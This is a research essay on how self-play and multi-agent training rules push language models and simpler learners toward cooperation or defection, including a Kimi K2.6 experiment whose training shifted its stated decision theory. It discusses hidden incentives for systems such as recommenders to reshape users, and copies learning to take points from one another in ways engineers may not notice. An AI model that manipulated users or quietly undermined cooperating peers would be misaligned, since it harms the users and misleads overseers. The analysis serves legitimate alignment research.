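With larger noise, evolution strategies can also find improvements that the gradient misses. In the coordination game where both copies receive 2 points if they both choose $a$ and 1 if they both choose $b$, the full gradient moves a shared policy that starts at $p = 0.3$ towards the worse convention, $b$. With shared noise of ±0.5 in the weight, the perturbed networks choose $a$ with probability 0.41 or 0.21 and have expected scores of 0.69 and 0.72, so evolution strategies also move the policy towards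 $b$. With noise of ±2, the probabilities are 0.76 and 0.05 and the expected scores are 1.21 and 0.90, so the update moves the policy towards $a$.

This advantage may be hard to keep in a large network. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves that the update converges to the ordinary gradient of the score as the number of weights $d$ grows, provided the noise in each weight shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{d}$ and the score changes smoothly near the current weights. If the copies are perturbed together, this is the full gradient, which can still lead to local optima. Larger noise can keep some higher-order effects, but for some smooth scores the update then grows without limit as $d$ increases.

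### Paying after the rescue

In the twin game, selection among whole policies favours the action that evidential decision theorists usually recommend. The favoured actions differ in a puzzle called Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller is stranded in the desert, and a driver who is good at reading people will take the traveller to town only if the driver expects to be paid on arrival. Once in town, the traveller has nothing more to gain by paying.

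Let the agent pay in town with probability $p$, and let the driver rescue it with that same probability. Rescue is worth 10, payment costs 1, and staying in the desert is worth 0. The expected reward is

$$V(p) = p\,(10 - p),$$

with slope $10 - 2p$, which is positive for every possible $p$. The best policy is always to pay, and it earns 9 points. A policy of never paying earns nothing, because the driver never stops.

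At $p = 0.5$ with noise of ±0.5, the two perturbed networks score an average of 5.84 and 3.63 points if the driver judges the same perturbed network that will act in town. The estimate is +2.20, so the agent learns to pay. If the driver judges the unperturbed network instead, the rescue probability stays at 0.5 and the estimate is −0.12.

REINFORCE gives the second answer if it credits only the act in town. The agent makes that choice only in episodes where the driver has already rescued it, and in those episodes it earns 9 if it pays and 10 if it doesn't. The average step is therefore $-p^2(1-p)$. As the agent learns not to pay, more episodes end in the desert, but the agent takes no action there, so those episodes produce no update.

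An evidential theorist in town would refuse to pay, the same choice that REINFORCE favors. It already knows that the driver rescued it, so paying is no further evidence of rescue, and it gets 9 for paying and 10 for refusing. In the twin game, the copy's move is still unknown, so the player's own choice can be evidence about it. An updateless agent pays because it compares policies by their value before the journey, and it still counts the desert episodes once it is in town. Evolution strategies score networks in the same way, since a network that is often left in the desert has a low average score.

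This comparison assumes that the agent knows it is really in town. Suppose instead that the driver makes the prediction by running the agent on a simulated arrival that the agent cannot tell from a real one. The agent then faces the absent-minded driver problem. Paying slightly more often in the simulation gains $10 - p$ per unit of probability. Paying slightly more often in the real town loses 1 per unit, but the agent reaches the town only with probability $p$, so the total is $(10 - p) - p = 10 - 2p$, which is again the slope of $V$. A causal reasoner who gives these two possibilities thirding weights would pay without being updateless. Likewise, REINFORCE would regain its missing term if the program counted the simulated choice as one of the agent's actions and credited it with the reward that followed.

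In Dai's coin game, the agent is asked to pay 100 dollars on heads and can win 10,000 dollars only on tails. If the predictor awards the prize with probability $p$, the agent's probability of paying on heads, the policy's expected value is $\tfrac12(10{,}000p) - \tfrac12(100p) = 4{,}950p$. The agent loses 100 dollars in every episode in which it pays, but networks that pay more often still have higher average scores.

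Salimans and colleagues replace each score by its rank in the population so that a few extreme scores do not dominate the update. This common refinement can remove the incentive to pay. Suppose that each perturbed network plays Dai's game once. Networks that paid on heads rank last, those that won the prize rank first, and all the others tie in the middle. Paying more often raises a network's chances of ranking last and of ranking first by the same amount. Its average rank therefore does not depend on $p$, and the update favors neither paying nor refusing. The incentive returns if each network plays many games and the program ranks the average scores.

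### A learner that plays its past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, ran experiments on what selection among networks adds to policy gradients. They were worried about systems such as news recommenders, which can become more accurate either by predicting users better or by changing users so they are easier to predict. They wanted to know which training methods would lead a learner to change users even if its designer wanted it only to predict them better.

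Their test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by one point. The payoffs are those of the twin game, halved and then lowered by half a point, and the agent's previous move replaces the copy's. The policy has a single weight, and REINFORCE trains it only on the reward from the current round. Since the previous move is already fixed by then, the agent should learn to defect, which is what the designers want in this test.

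Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method that trains many learners in parallel and lets the successful ones replace the others. After every $T$ rounds, the program compares the learners' latest rewards. It overwrites the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, including their weights, and then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Between these steps, the learners still train with REINFORCE.

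The learners almost never cooperated without selection, but they often did with it if the population was large and $T$ was small. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to cooperate a lot. When $T$ is small, selection happens more often, so REINFORCE has less time to undo its effects.

One explanation is that when selection happens only after several rounds, the benefits of cooperating arrive before the program compares the learners. But cooperation also appeared at $T = 1$, when the program compared rewards from a single round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also acts on a correlation, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, which makes its current reward higher. A learner that cooperates with a steady probability $c$ earns $(c-1)/2$ per round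 on average, which is highest at $c = 1$. Selection compares these averages, while REINFORCE compares the two possible current moves with the previous move held fixed.

Two control experiments support the view that both explanations play a part. When Krueger and colleagues replaced selection with a second REINFORCE loop that maximised the total reward over $T$ rounds, cooperation appeared only for $T > 1$. In a Q-learner that maximises only immediate reward and has no selection around it, only the correlation can lead to cooperation. In 10 of 30 runs it still cooperated most of the time, with its two table entries almost equal, much like the switching learner in Newcomb's problem. Without a favourable start, however, it always learned to defect.

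Krueger and colleagues also follow what happens when one of five cooperators starts to defect under selection at $T = 1$. The defector earns half a point in the first round, while the others earn 0, so the program copies it over one of them. The copy inherits an environment where the last move was cooperation, so it also earns half a point. If we continue the example, both defectors then play in environments where their own last move was defection and earn −0.5 a round, and the program replaces them with cooperators one after the other.

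The experiment is small and shows only that selection can overcome a learning rule that favours defection. In a simulated news recommender with 20 learners, selection raised accuracy faster but also made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%.

### Selection within and between groups

Krueger and colleagues had a remedy, which they call context swapping. The program moves the learners from one copy of the environment to another, so that each learner inherits the consequences of somebody else's last move. This brought cooperation close to the level without selection in most settings, although it still reached 20% with 10 learners and $T = 1$. A learner that cooperates now raises the reward of the next learner to arrive, which may be a rival for survival. (In the news recommender, swapping did not reduce the drift.)

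Biologists draw a similar contrast when they explain how costly helping can evolve. Suppose that half of a population always cooperates in the twin game, the other half always defects, and the players meet in random pairs. Within a mixed pair, the defector earns 2 points and the cooperator −1. Between pairs, those with more cooperators do better: two cooperators average 1 point, a mixed pair averages half a point, and two defectors get nothing. If individuals reproduce according to their own scores, defectors win because they average 1 point and cooperators average 0. Cooperation spreads if whole pairs reproduce according to their combined scores.

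When a network plays only its own copy, both members of every pair are the same, so selection can act only on differences between pairs, and this favours cooperation. Intermediate cases follow Hamilton's rule, by which helping spreads if $rb > c$, where $b$ is the other player's gain, $c$ is the helper's loss, and $r$ is their relatedness. In the twin game $b = 2$ and $c = 1$, so $r$ must exceed 1/2, the same threshold as for correlated noise.

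Relatedness in this sense measures how far two players share their *differences* from the rest of the population. All the perturbed networks in a round of evolution strategies have nearly the same weights, but if they play each other with independent noise, $r$ is zero and they learn to defect. For training to favour cooperation, both players must share the variation that the program selects on, not just the same weights.

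### Language models tuned by evolution strategies

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) searched at random among the billions of weights in a language model, using only 30 perturbed models per round. Such a search had seemed hopeless until recently. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target value. The search raised a Qwen model with 3 billion weights from 10.0% correct to 60.5%. PPO raised the same model to 20.1%, and GRPO, a policy-gradient method that scores each answer against the average of its group, raised it to 32.5%.

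Sarkar and colleagues made the method much faster by building each perturbation from a few small matrices, and used it on models with up to 14 billion weights. Their largest model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 13% to 30%. Other researchers disagree about the method's side effects. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports damage to abilities outside the training task, while *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) objects that one such finding came from a single model, training task and held-out benchmark.

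None of these language-model experiments has copies of a model play a game with each other. Sarkar and colleagues also tried their method in multi-agent reinforcement learning, but there they compared it with ordinary evolution strategies, and they list training language models to interact with other agents as a future use. Two related papers have titles that can mislead. The cooperation in *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) is between searches in different parts of one model's weights, whose results are combined. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), language models write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and selection acts on the strategies while the models' weights stay fixed. Cooperative strategies usually did well.

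Existing programs would not all give the same result on the twin game. Qiu and colleagues load one perturbed model at a time into each process and score it on whole answers. If that model played both seats, the two copies would share the same noise, and the model should learn to cooperate. But their model always picks its most probable next word, so two copies with the same prompt would give the same answer and could not learn a mixed policy in games where one is best.

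Sarkar and colleagues' program is fast partly because it can give every answer in a batch its own perturbation. If an engineer entered the two players' answers as separate items in the batch, each with its own score, the two copies of the model would be perturbed separately and the model would learn to defect. Using the same perturbation for both players in each game would train it to cooperate instead.

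## A language model trained in games against its own copies: the Kimi K2.6 experiment

In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, learns from games against its own copies. If each answer earns credit only for its own reward, the arithmetic of the one-shot game implies that the model should learn to defect, and it did. The researchers were more interested in what else would change, since a language model, unlike the networks in the earlier cases, can answer questions about decision theory. Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors had asked in 2024 whether training in games like this would make a model "broadly inclined toward CDT, including on more abstract questions".

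### Thirty-two versions of one game

The training used 32 short prompts. Each describes a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the model and another instance of itself with the same weights and prompt. In 21 of them, the game is presented as a story, such as two vendors setting prices at a one-day fair or two laboratories deciding whether to check a result before publishing it. The other 11 are bare tasks. In one, the model writes a haiku, and mentioning a river counts as cooperating. In another, it names a whole number, and a prime counts as cooperating.

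No prompt contains words like "prisoner", "defect", "twin" or "decision theory", but Kimi still reliably recognised the game. The disguise is not quite complete, because four prompts state that the model's choice has no direct effect on its copy's choice and that the two choices may differ, and three of those use the word "causal".

Half of the prompts use the twin game's payoffs. In the other 16, a lone defector earns +10 instead of +2, as in the variant where the best shared policy is to cooperate 9/16 of the time. Even a model that followed this policy would defect on an average of seven of those 16 prompts.

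Kimi wrote 512 answers at each of the 70 training steps, 16 to each prompt. The researchers trained a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adjusts a large model by training relatively few numbers. It adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix, and training changes only the thin ones. Here they had rank 32, meaning that their short side was 32 numbers long. All 16 answers to a prompt come from the same adjusted weights, so this is parameter sharing, as in the earlier cases. The researchers did not tune the training settings, and they stopped when training had converged.

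### How an answer earns its grade

Every answer plays each of the other 15 in its group, and its grade is the average number of points it earns in those games. The program then subtracts the group's average grade from the answer's grade and reinforces the answer in proportion to the difference. This method is Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide the difference by the spread of the grades.

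Suppose that Kimi cooperates in 90% of its answers to a +2 prompt. In a large group, cooperative answers earn $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$ points on average, and defecting answers earn $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. The group's average is 0.9, so cooperative answers score 0.1 below it and defecting answers score 0.9 above it. Training therefore makes defection more likely and, as in the one-shot game, lowers the next group's expected average.

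The pattern is the same in a group of 16. If 14 answers cooperate and two defect, each cooperator's grade is 11/15, or about 0.73, and each defector's is 28/15, or about 1.87. The researchers prove that a defector never gets a lower grade than a cooperator in the same group. If all 16 answers cooperate or all 16 defect, their grades are equal and the prompt produces no update. This is a good reason to choose prompts on which the untrained model cooperates at different rates, as the researchers did.

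Grading each answer against all the others also avoids some unlucky pairings. With two cooperators and two defectors, for example, the program might by chance pair the cooperators with each other and the defectors with each other. The cooperators would then earn 1 each and the defectors 0, and that step would reinforce cooperation. The researchers expect such details to affect the speed and stability of learning but not its final result.

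One reader commented that models rewarded for doing better than their peers will of course defect against them, and even try to hurt them. We can work out how much of the push towards defection comes from the comparison with peers. When one answer in a group of $n$ switches to cooperating, it changes its own grade and also raises the grades of the answers it plays. On average, the total change across the group is the full gradient, so the group's average changes by $1/n$ of that. The program subtracts the group's average, so on a +2 prompt the average update follows

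$$\text{individual gradient} - \tfrac{1}{n} \times \text{full gradient} = -1 - \tfrac{1}{16}.$$

With $n = 2$ this gives −1.5, the value we found earlier for players scored against the average of their own pair. In a group of 16, the comparison with peers accounts for only 1/17 of the gradient. The rest is the ordinary individual gradient, which would remain if the program reinforced the raw grades.

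### Should a training score go down?

Another reader of the Kimi note pointed out that the average reward was lower at the end of training than at the start, and asked whether the setup ignores average performance. Someone replied that standard methods improve a policy as if its copies stayed the same, so the trained policy should do better than the original against the same opponent.

The table shows the player's expected points for a policy that starts at 90% cooperation on a +2 prompt and ends up always defecting.

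| | Against the original policy | Against the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Trained policy | 1.8 | 0 |

The trained policy scores 0.9 more than the original against either opponent. But training changes the policy in both seats, so the self-play score falls from 0.9 to 0.

This did not satisfy the critics in the thread. One compared the result to training a model to predict the next word and seeing its error rise throughout training, which the critic called "brain damage". The thread also includes an example with two levers. The first gives 1 or 2 with equal probability, averaging 1.5. The second gives 1 six times in seven and 3 otherwise, averaging about 1.29. The critic thought Kimi had in effect learned to pull the second lever and invent reasons for doing so.

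Defenders answered with a comparison to chess. If strong players draw more often than weak ones, a program that trains against itself will win a smaller share of its games as it improves. A critic objected that chess is zero-sum, so the average score can't fall. Defenders replied that if wins were scored as +10 and losses as −1, more draws would lower the average.

The lever example leaves out the cause of the problem, which is that payoffs in the twin game depend on the policy being trained. The points available to each answer depend on how often the other answers cooperate, and those answers come from the same weights. A lever's payouts don't depend on how often the player pulls it, so REINFORCE would normally find the better lever. Some defenders said Bell and colleagues had predicted the experiment's outcome. The researchers' theorem covers value learners, and Dr. GRPO is a policy-gradient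 method, but calculating the individual gradient leads to the same conclusion here.

The algorithm did what its update rule implies, so the falling score is not a sign of a programming error. Whether it was the right algorithm depends on the designer's goal. If the goal is a policy that does well against opponents whose behaviour is fixed, the self-play score is the wrong measure, and a test against a frozen opponent would show the improvement. If the goal is for the copies to maximise their combined reward, the critics are right that this training fails. The remedy suggested in the comments is to reinforce answers by the team's total reward. One defender thinks AI companies probably already do this when they train subagents, which are copies of a model that work on parts of a larger task.

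The average can also rise before it falls. On a +10 prompt, a policy that starts near full cooperation earns about 1 point per answer. As it learns to defect, the average rises to 2.53 at 9/16 cooperation, then falls towards 0. One reply added that in more realistic training, models would also improve at some main task, so their overall performance would probably go up. Engineers who watched only the total would then have no warning that the copies were learning to take points from one another.

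### From holding the price to cutting it

For the prompt about two vendors, the researchers print Kimi's answers from three points in training. A vendor cooperates by keeping the standard price and defects by slashing it.

At step 1, Kimi goes back and forth at length. It first reasons that slashing the price pays more whatever the other vendor does. It then notes that the other vendor is the same model and brings up superrationality, Douglas Hofstadter's idea that identical reasoners should choose as if each were choosing for all of them. It considers whether random sampling could make the two answers differ, sets that possibility aside, and keeps the standard price.

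Kimi's answer from step 35, halfway through training, is much like the first. It works through the same case for slashing and rejects it on the grounds that identical copies cannot make different choices. Its conclusion on this prompt shows no sign of CDT.

By step 70 the reasoning is much shorter. Kimi lists the payoffs, finds that slashing is better whatever the other vendor does, and slashes. According to this reasoning, both vendors would gain by keeping their prices up, but each would then have a reason to undercut the other. Kimi also treats its choice as unable to influence the other vendor's, because the two are simultaneous. It now treats the fact that the other vendor is a copy as a reason to expect both to slash.

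The earlier answers relied partly on the false belief that mismatched choices were practically impossible. The copies draw their answers separately, and mismatches count towards the grades in any group with mixed choices. Training could have discouraged cooperation by correcting this belief, since an evidential theorist also defects if the correlation between the copies is weak enough. The answer from step 70 doesn't fit that explanation well, because Kimi still predicts that its copy will reason as it does but no longer treats this as a reason to cooperate. However, these are single samples from one prompt, and other answers may have changed differently.

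### What carried over to questions about decision theory

To measure Kimi's attitudes outside the games, the researchers used DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark), which Oesterheld and co-authors introduced in 2024. The research organisation Epoch AI describes it as 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions about situations in which an agent's decision is evidence about what similar agents do. Of these, 407 test capability and have correct answers. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Oesterheld wrote most of them and Emery Cooper independently checked every answer. The best models get nearly all of them right.

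The other 130 questions ask about attitudes, such as whether to one-box in Newcomb's problem, and have no agreed answer. The benchmark scores each reply as agreeing with EDT only, with CDT only, with both or with neither. FDT has no category of its own, although it often gives the same answer as EDT. This matters because Kimi's answers to open questions mostly favoured FDT or UDT when they rejected CDT.

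After training, 24 of Kimi's replies to the attitude questions switched from agreeing with EDT only to agreeing with CDT only, and two switched the other way. One more went from agreeing with neither theory to agreeing with CDT only. If each of the 26 replies that switched between the two theories had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least 24 switching to CDT would be about five in a million. The net change is about 32% of the replies that originally agreed with EDT only.

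These counts use one reply per question, so some of the changes are probably luck, although luck alone should have produced more changes in the other direction. The kinds of question that changed are also informative:

| Kind of question | Moved to CDT only | Moved to EDT only |
|---|---|---|
| Several parties | 8 | 0 |
| A predictor | 7 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | 3 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 0 |
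| Abstract | 3 | 2 |

In a stag hunt, two players do best by hunting the stag together, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing. Most of the change is in answers to concrete problems, some of which closely resemble the training game, as Newcomb's problem can. On the benchmark's abstract questions, the net change is only one reply, which is weak evidence that training changed Kimi's view of decision theory in general.

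Better evidence comes from an open question about Kimi's overall favourite decision theory. In 1,000 samples, the trained model named CDT 3.4 times as often as the untrained one. The researchers also asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma. Kimi said yes in none of 20 samples before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. The training prompts never use that name for the game, so Kimi had at least connected what it learned with the textbook problem.

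Kimi still seemed to understand the theories, answering just under 90% of the capability questions correctly. When someone asked in the comments whether the training had made the model stupider, one person replied that there was a slight decline that was hard to distinguish from sampling noise.

Readers disagreed about how surprising this was. One had expected training to favour causal behaviour, but not to change what the model says about decision theory in the abstract. Another thought the change made sense, partly because people associate CDT with defecting in prisoner's dilemmas. On that account, a model that has learned to defect becomes more likely to approve of CDT. This would explain the answers to the open question well. It would also explain some of the changes in predictor problems, because CDT is equally well known for two-boxing.

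### The LessWrong answers

How Kimi applies its new view depends on how a question is phrased. Several of the researchers' questions concern LessWrong, an internet forum where FDT and UDT have many supporters. In one, taken from DTBench, Kimi is told that one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing among the forum's users in a 2013 survey, and has to say whether, given this, it agrees more with EDT or with CDT.

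| Question | Answer counted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma irrational? | Yes | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Does LessWrong recommend irrational behaviour in that game? | Yes | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| EDT or CDT, given the LessWrong survey? | CDT | 118 of 997 | 253 of 998 |
| Are LessWrong users systematically overconfident? | Yes | 80 of 100 | 58 of 100 |

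The trained model's answers in the first two rows conflict. It usually answers that cooperation is irrational, but when the question mentions LessWrong, it reasons its way to agreeing with the forum that cooperation is rational. Its leaning towards CDT therefore varies with the question. Even on the survey question, where CDT became more than twice as common, three quarters of the replies still favour EDT.

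In an earlier training run, Kimi had answered the survey question with CDT and dismissed LessWrong's users as amateurs and "wannabe rationalists". The untrained model already made similar remarks in about 1,000 samples the researchers took from it. Just over half of its pro-CDT replies criticised the forum using at least one hostile term from a list of 25, compared with just over a third of the trained model's. The researchers also had another model, Claude Opus 5, compare passages about LessWrong without knowing which version of Kimi had written them. Replies that chose CDT were more negative, but among replies that chose the same theory, training made no clear difference.

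The hostility therefore seems to come with choosing CDT, which the trained model does more often. Comparing only two transcripts would have made the change in attitude look much bigger than it does in the larger samples, and the three answers about market prices could mislead in the same way.

### From a test case to ordinary training

The researchers claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They designed the games and the scoring to make it easy to observe, and they think companies are very unlikely to train models on prompts that copy the twin prisoner's dilemma so closely. In more general training with several agents, the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker and noisier, and training aimed at a different decision theory could perhaps override it easily. But the total amount of such multi-agent training may be very large. The researchers have no good estimate of how these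 factors balance out.

The evidence also comes from only one final run on one model. The researchers describe the results of an earlier run as broadly similar, but they changed the prompts partway through it. It would be useful to train a second model on the same prompts but reward it with each pair's total. That model should learn to cooperate on the +2 prompts. If it also became more sympathetic to CDT, long practice with game-theory puzzles would explain the shift better than practice in defecting. The researchers give the address of the trained model on Tinker, the service they used for training, so other people can at least ask it new questions.

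One reader predicted that training on Parfit's hitchhiker, or on elections with a small penalty for voting, would also increase sympathy for CDT. Another wondered what would happen if someone told the trained model how it got its opinion. The model might decide that the training was an illegitimate influence and move back toward its earlier view.

The researchers propose a contest between two teams. A red team would try to build more realistic training that produces sympathy for CDT, and a blue team would look for ways to prevent it. The blue team might teach the model to pick the policy that it would selfishly want every instance with the same prompt to follow, and then to follow it. The model's reasoning would then include the policy-level counterfactual, whatever the update rule does. The researchers argue that a model trained this way would always cooperate, so there would be no defecting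 answers to reinforce.

That is true of the +2 prompts. On the +10 prompts, the best shared policy defects 7/16 of the time, so training would have plenty of defections to work with unless the model considered only always cooperating and always defecting. The researchers describe the same weakness with a temptation of 4 points, where the best shared policy cooperates 75% of the time. Language models may not be able to randomise reliably in their own reasoning. If they can't, the researchers expect training to make the model more and more miscalibrated, or its reasoning more motivated, until it always defects.

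The blue team could respond by giving the model a tool that generates random numbers. The numbers come from outside the model, so as long as every answer follows the plan for the number drawn, training again has nothing to strengthen.

The blue team could also try the opposite approach, known as inoculation prompting, and tell the model to reason according to CDT during the games. Training might then tie Kimi's causal reasoning to the instruction, so that it disappears when the instruction is removed. The researchers warn that the instruction would also produce more defecting answers for training to reinforce, and the habit of defecting might persist without it.

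## How language models are trained alongside their own copies

The Kimi researchers designed their games to expose an effect, but most people who train a language model alongside copies of itself want a better reasoner or a more productive team. None of the systems described here learned from a twin prisoner's dilemma, so any claim about what they would learn from one is an inference from their update rules. The result would depend mainly on which reward multiplies the gradient for each player's actions and which players' weights are updated.

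### Self-play between opponents

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on noughts and crosses, a very small version of poker and a simple negotiation game. One set of weights plays both seats, and the prompt specifies which one the model is playing. Each game ends with a score of 1, 0 or −1 for the first player and the opposite score for the second.

The update is REINFORCE. If $T_0$ and $T_1$ are the two players' turns and $y_t$ is what the model wrote at turn $t$, one game contributes

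$$R_0\sum_{t \in T_0}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t) \;+\; R_1\sum_{t \in T_1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t), \qquad R_1 = -R_0.$$

Each player's turns earn credit only for that player's result. This is the own-reward rule, so on average the weights follow the individual gradient.

As with chess, the rules that keep the copy term would not teach the model to play well. If the program credited every turn with the first player's result, the model would learn to win when it moves first and to lose on purpose when it moves second. If it alternated between the two players' results, the opposing lessons would cancel on average.

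Liu and colleagues subtract a separate baseline for each seat, because moving first is an advantage in some games. The baseline $b$ is a running average of that seat's results, and the program includes the current result in the average before subtracting it. That seems to break the rule that a baseline must not depend on the player's own action. But if the old average has weight $\alpha$, the adjusted reward is

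$$R - \big[\alpha b + (1-\alpha)R\big] = \alpha(R - b),$$

so the only effect is to shrink every step by the same factor. *Stratagem* (2026), which builds on this method, describes the same shared policy and seat baselines.

A baseline doesn't change the average update, so training pushes in the same direction on average, but it reduces noise that can ruin a model. Without the seat baselines, the models stopped reasoning after about 200 training steps and produced empty thinking traces.

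Training with the baselines raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight reasoning benchmarks. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it to 39.7%. The games contained no benchmark problems, so habits that a model learns by playing its copy can carry over to tasks very different from the game, as they did in Kimi's answers about decision theory.

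In the twin game, this method should train the network to defect, because it credits each player with only its own points. The two seats are alike, so separate baselines would make no difference on average. Scoring the game as a contest, with 1 for the player who gets more points and −1 for the other, would also favour defection, because mutual cooperation would be a draw and score no higher than mutual defection.

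The inference fits what researchers have long seen with separate learners. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) note in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that agents that each optimise their own reward generally fail to cooperate in social dilemmas. Their method also credits an action with rewards from later games, played after the other players have learned from it, whereas SPIRAL credits an action only with rewards from the same game.

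### One result for the whole team

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trains a model with 120 billion weights to work as an organisation. One copy is the chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, copies with different prompts and histories. They share files and write to each other on a message board.

The program adds up the rewards that all the copies earn and compares the total with the totals from other attempts at the same task, in groups of 16. It then applies the difference to every token (word fragment) that any of the copies wrote. It doesn't estimate how much each copy contributed or freeze any copy's weights.

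As in the team games, training on every player's experience with a shared reward gives the full gradient, apart from the approximations that practical methods make. The model should therefore learn to cooperate if it were trained on the twin game with the game's points as rewards. With +10 for a lone defector, it should learn to cooperate 9/16 of the time, or do better by using the message board to agree on who defects. This is again an inference, and it applies only to games the model trains on.

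Zarov and colleagues also tested the model on games it was not trained on. In a public goods game, which resembles the prisoner's dilemma but has more players, each player decides how much of its money to put into a common pool. The average contribution was 49% at training step 50, 81% at step 100 and 31% at step 150, and ended at about 51%. When players could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training.

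In a stag hunt that needed six of the eight players, the share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%. In the published samples, agents look at how many players chose the stag last time, doubt that enough will join them, and take the guaranteed prize. The tests follow only one training run, so they can't establish that the collective reward caused the decline, but they do show that training on such a reward does not reliably make a model more cooperative in new games.

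Training raised the model's average score on 16 benchmarks from 46.3% to 51.8%. On a set of hard proof problems, an organisation with eight specialists scored 39.0%, compared with 23.8% for a single agent. Much of the organisation's advantage came from using more computation. A single agent allowed to write as many tokens recovered about four fifths of it, but took about three times as long.

### When each role gets its own reward

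Rewarding every role for the team's final result also rewards some mistakes. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained several small teams this way. In one, three "voters" solve a problem separately and an "aggregator" chooses or combines their answers. A voter with a wrong answer still earns credit if the team gets the problem right. This adds noise to the update, but on average the update still increases the same team reward.

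*Visual Para-Thinker++* (2026) avoids the problem by separating the rewards. Several workers and a summariser share one set of weights. The method trains the summariser and the main agent that starts the process on the final result, and trains each worker's tokens on that worker's own reward. A worker therefore gets no credit for helping the others unless its own reward includes that help. If two such workers played the twin game for their own points, they should learn to defect, even though they share weights and belong to a team.

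Other designers mix the two kinds of reward. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, give each agent

$$r_i = \alpha\, r^{\text{team}} + r_i^{\text{local}},$$

with $\alpha = 1$ in their experiments. In their programming team, a coder writes a program and a tester writes tests for it. The team reward is the share of a trusted set of tests that the program passes. The coder's local reward is its own code's pass rate, and the tester's is the share of its tests that a known correct program passes.

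AT-GRPO compares four possible actions for one agent at the same point in an episode, then continues with the best one. Ordinary GRPO compares whole episodes, in which the agents may be in quite different situations by the second turn. The change makes a large difference in some tasks, such as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, where a shared model with 8 billion weights reached 30% with ordinary GRPO and 96% with AT-GRPO.

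The four-way comparison changes one action and holds the rest of the situation fixed, as the individual gradient does. Whether this leads to cooperation depends on the reward. Suppose that the local reward in the twin game is a player's own points and the team reward is the total for both players. The individual gradient is −1 for the first and +1 for the second, so the mixture gives

$$\alpha - 1.$$

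At $\alpha = 1$, training would favour neither cooperation nor defection. If the team reward were the players' average instead of their total, the gradient would be $\alpha/2 - 1$, and training at $\alpha = 1$ would favour defection, even though an engineer might see the switch as only a change of units.

In the +10 game, the individual gradient is $-1 - 8q$ for a player's own points and $9 - 16q$ for the total. With $\alpha = 1$ they add up to $8 - 24q$, so a shared policy would settle at 1/3 cooperation, between the zero reached with own points alone and the 9/16 reached with the total alone. Mixed rewards can thus lead to a policy that is best neither for each player alone nor for the pair. This use of the reward formula is hypothetical, since Zhao and colleagues trained on puzzles, programming and mathematics.

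### What sharing weights gains and costs

Sharing weights lets every role learn from the others' experience, but the roles may need different skills. Several groups have therefore trained the same team both with one policy for all roles and with a separate policy for each role. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after training.

| Experiment | Model size | One shared policy | One policy per role |
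|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, programming (LiveCodeBench) | 1.7 billion | 20.9 | 24.0 |
| Same test | 8 billion | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues, mathematics (OlympiadBench) | 1.7 billion | 39.6 | 35.2 |
| Zeng and colleagues, mathematics by voting | 0.6 billion | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| Same test | 1.7 billion | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| Same test | 4 billion | 59.4 | 68.2 |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that sharing helped in mathematics because both agents have to reason about the problem, whereas coding and testing are more distinct. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) reports that a shared policy for a searcher and an answer writer performed slightly better early in training, but separate policies later overtook it.

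Zeng and colleagues attribute much of the shared policy's disadvantage to how their program weighted answers of different lengths. REINFORCE uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Their program used the average instead, which shrinks the contribution of long answers. The aggregator writes much less than the voters, so it got a disproportionately large share of the gradient, and the voters learned slowly. When Zeng and colleagues changed the weighting, the shared policy learned as fast as separate policies and reached as high a peak. Both declined after the peak.

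Such weighting mostly changes how fast each role learns when the roles have separate policies, but when they share parameters, it can also change the policy that training converges to. If the program gave the absent-minded driver's decisions at the second junction half their proper weight, the average update would follow $(4 - 3p) - \tfrac{3}{2}p$, and $p$ would settle at 8/9 instead of 2/3. A team reward therefore produces the full gradient only if the program also weights the roles correctly.

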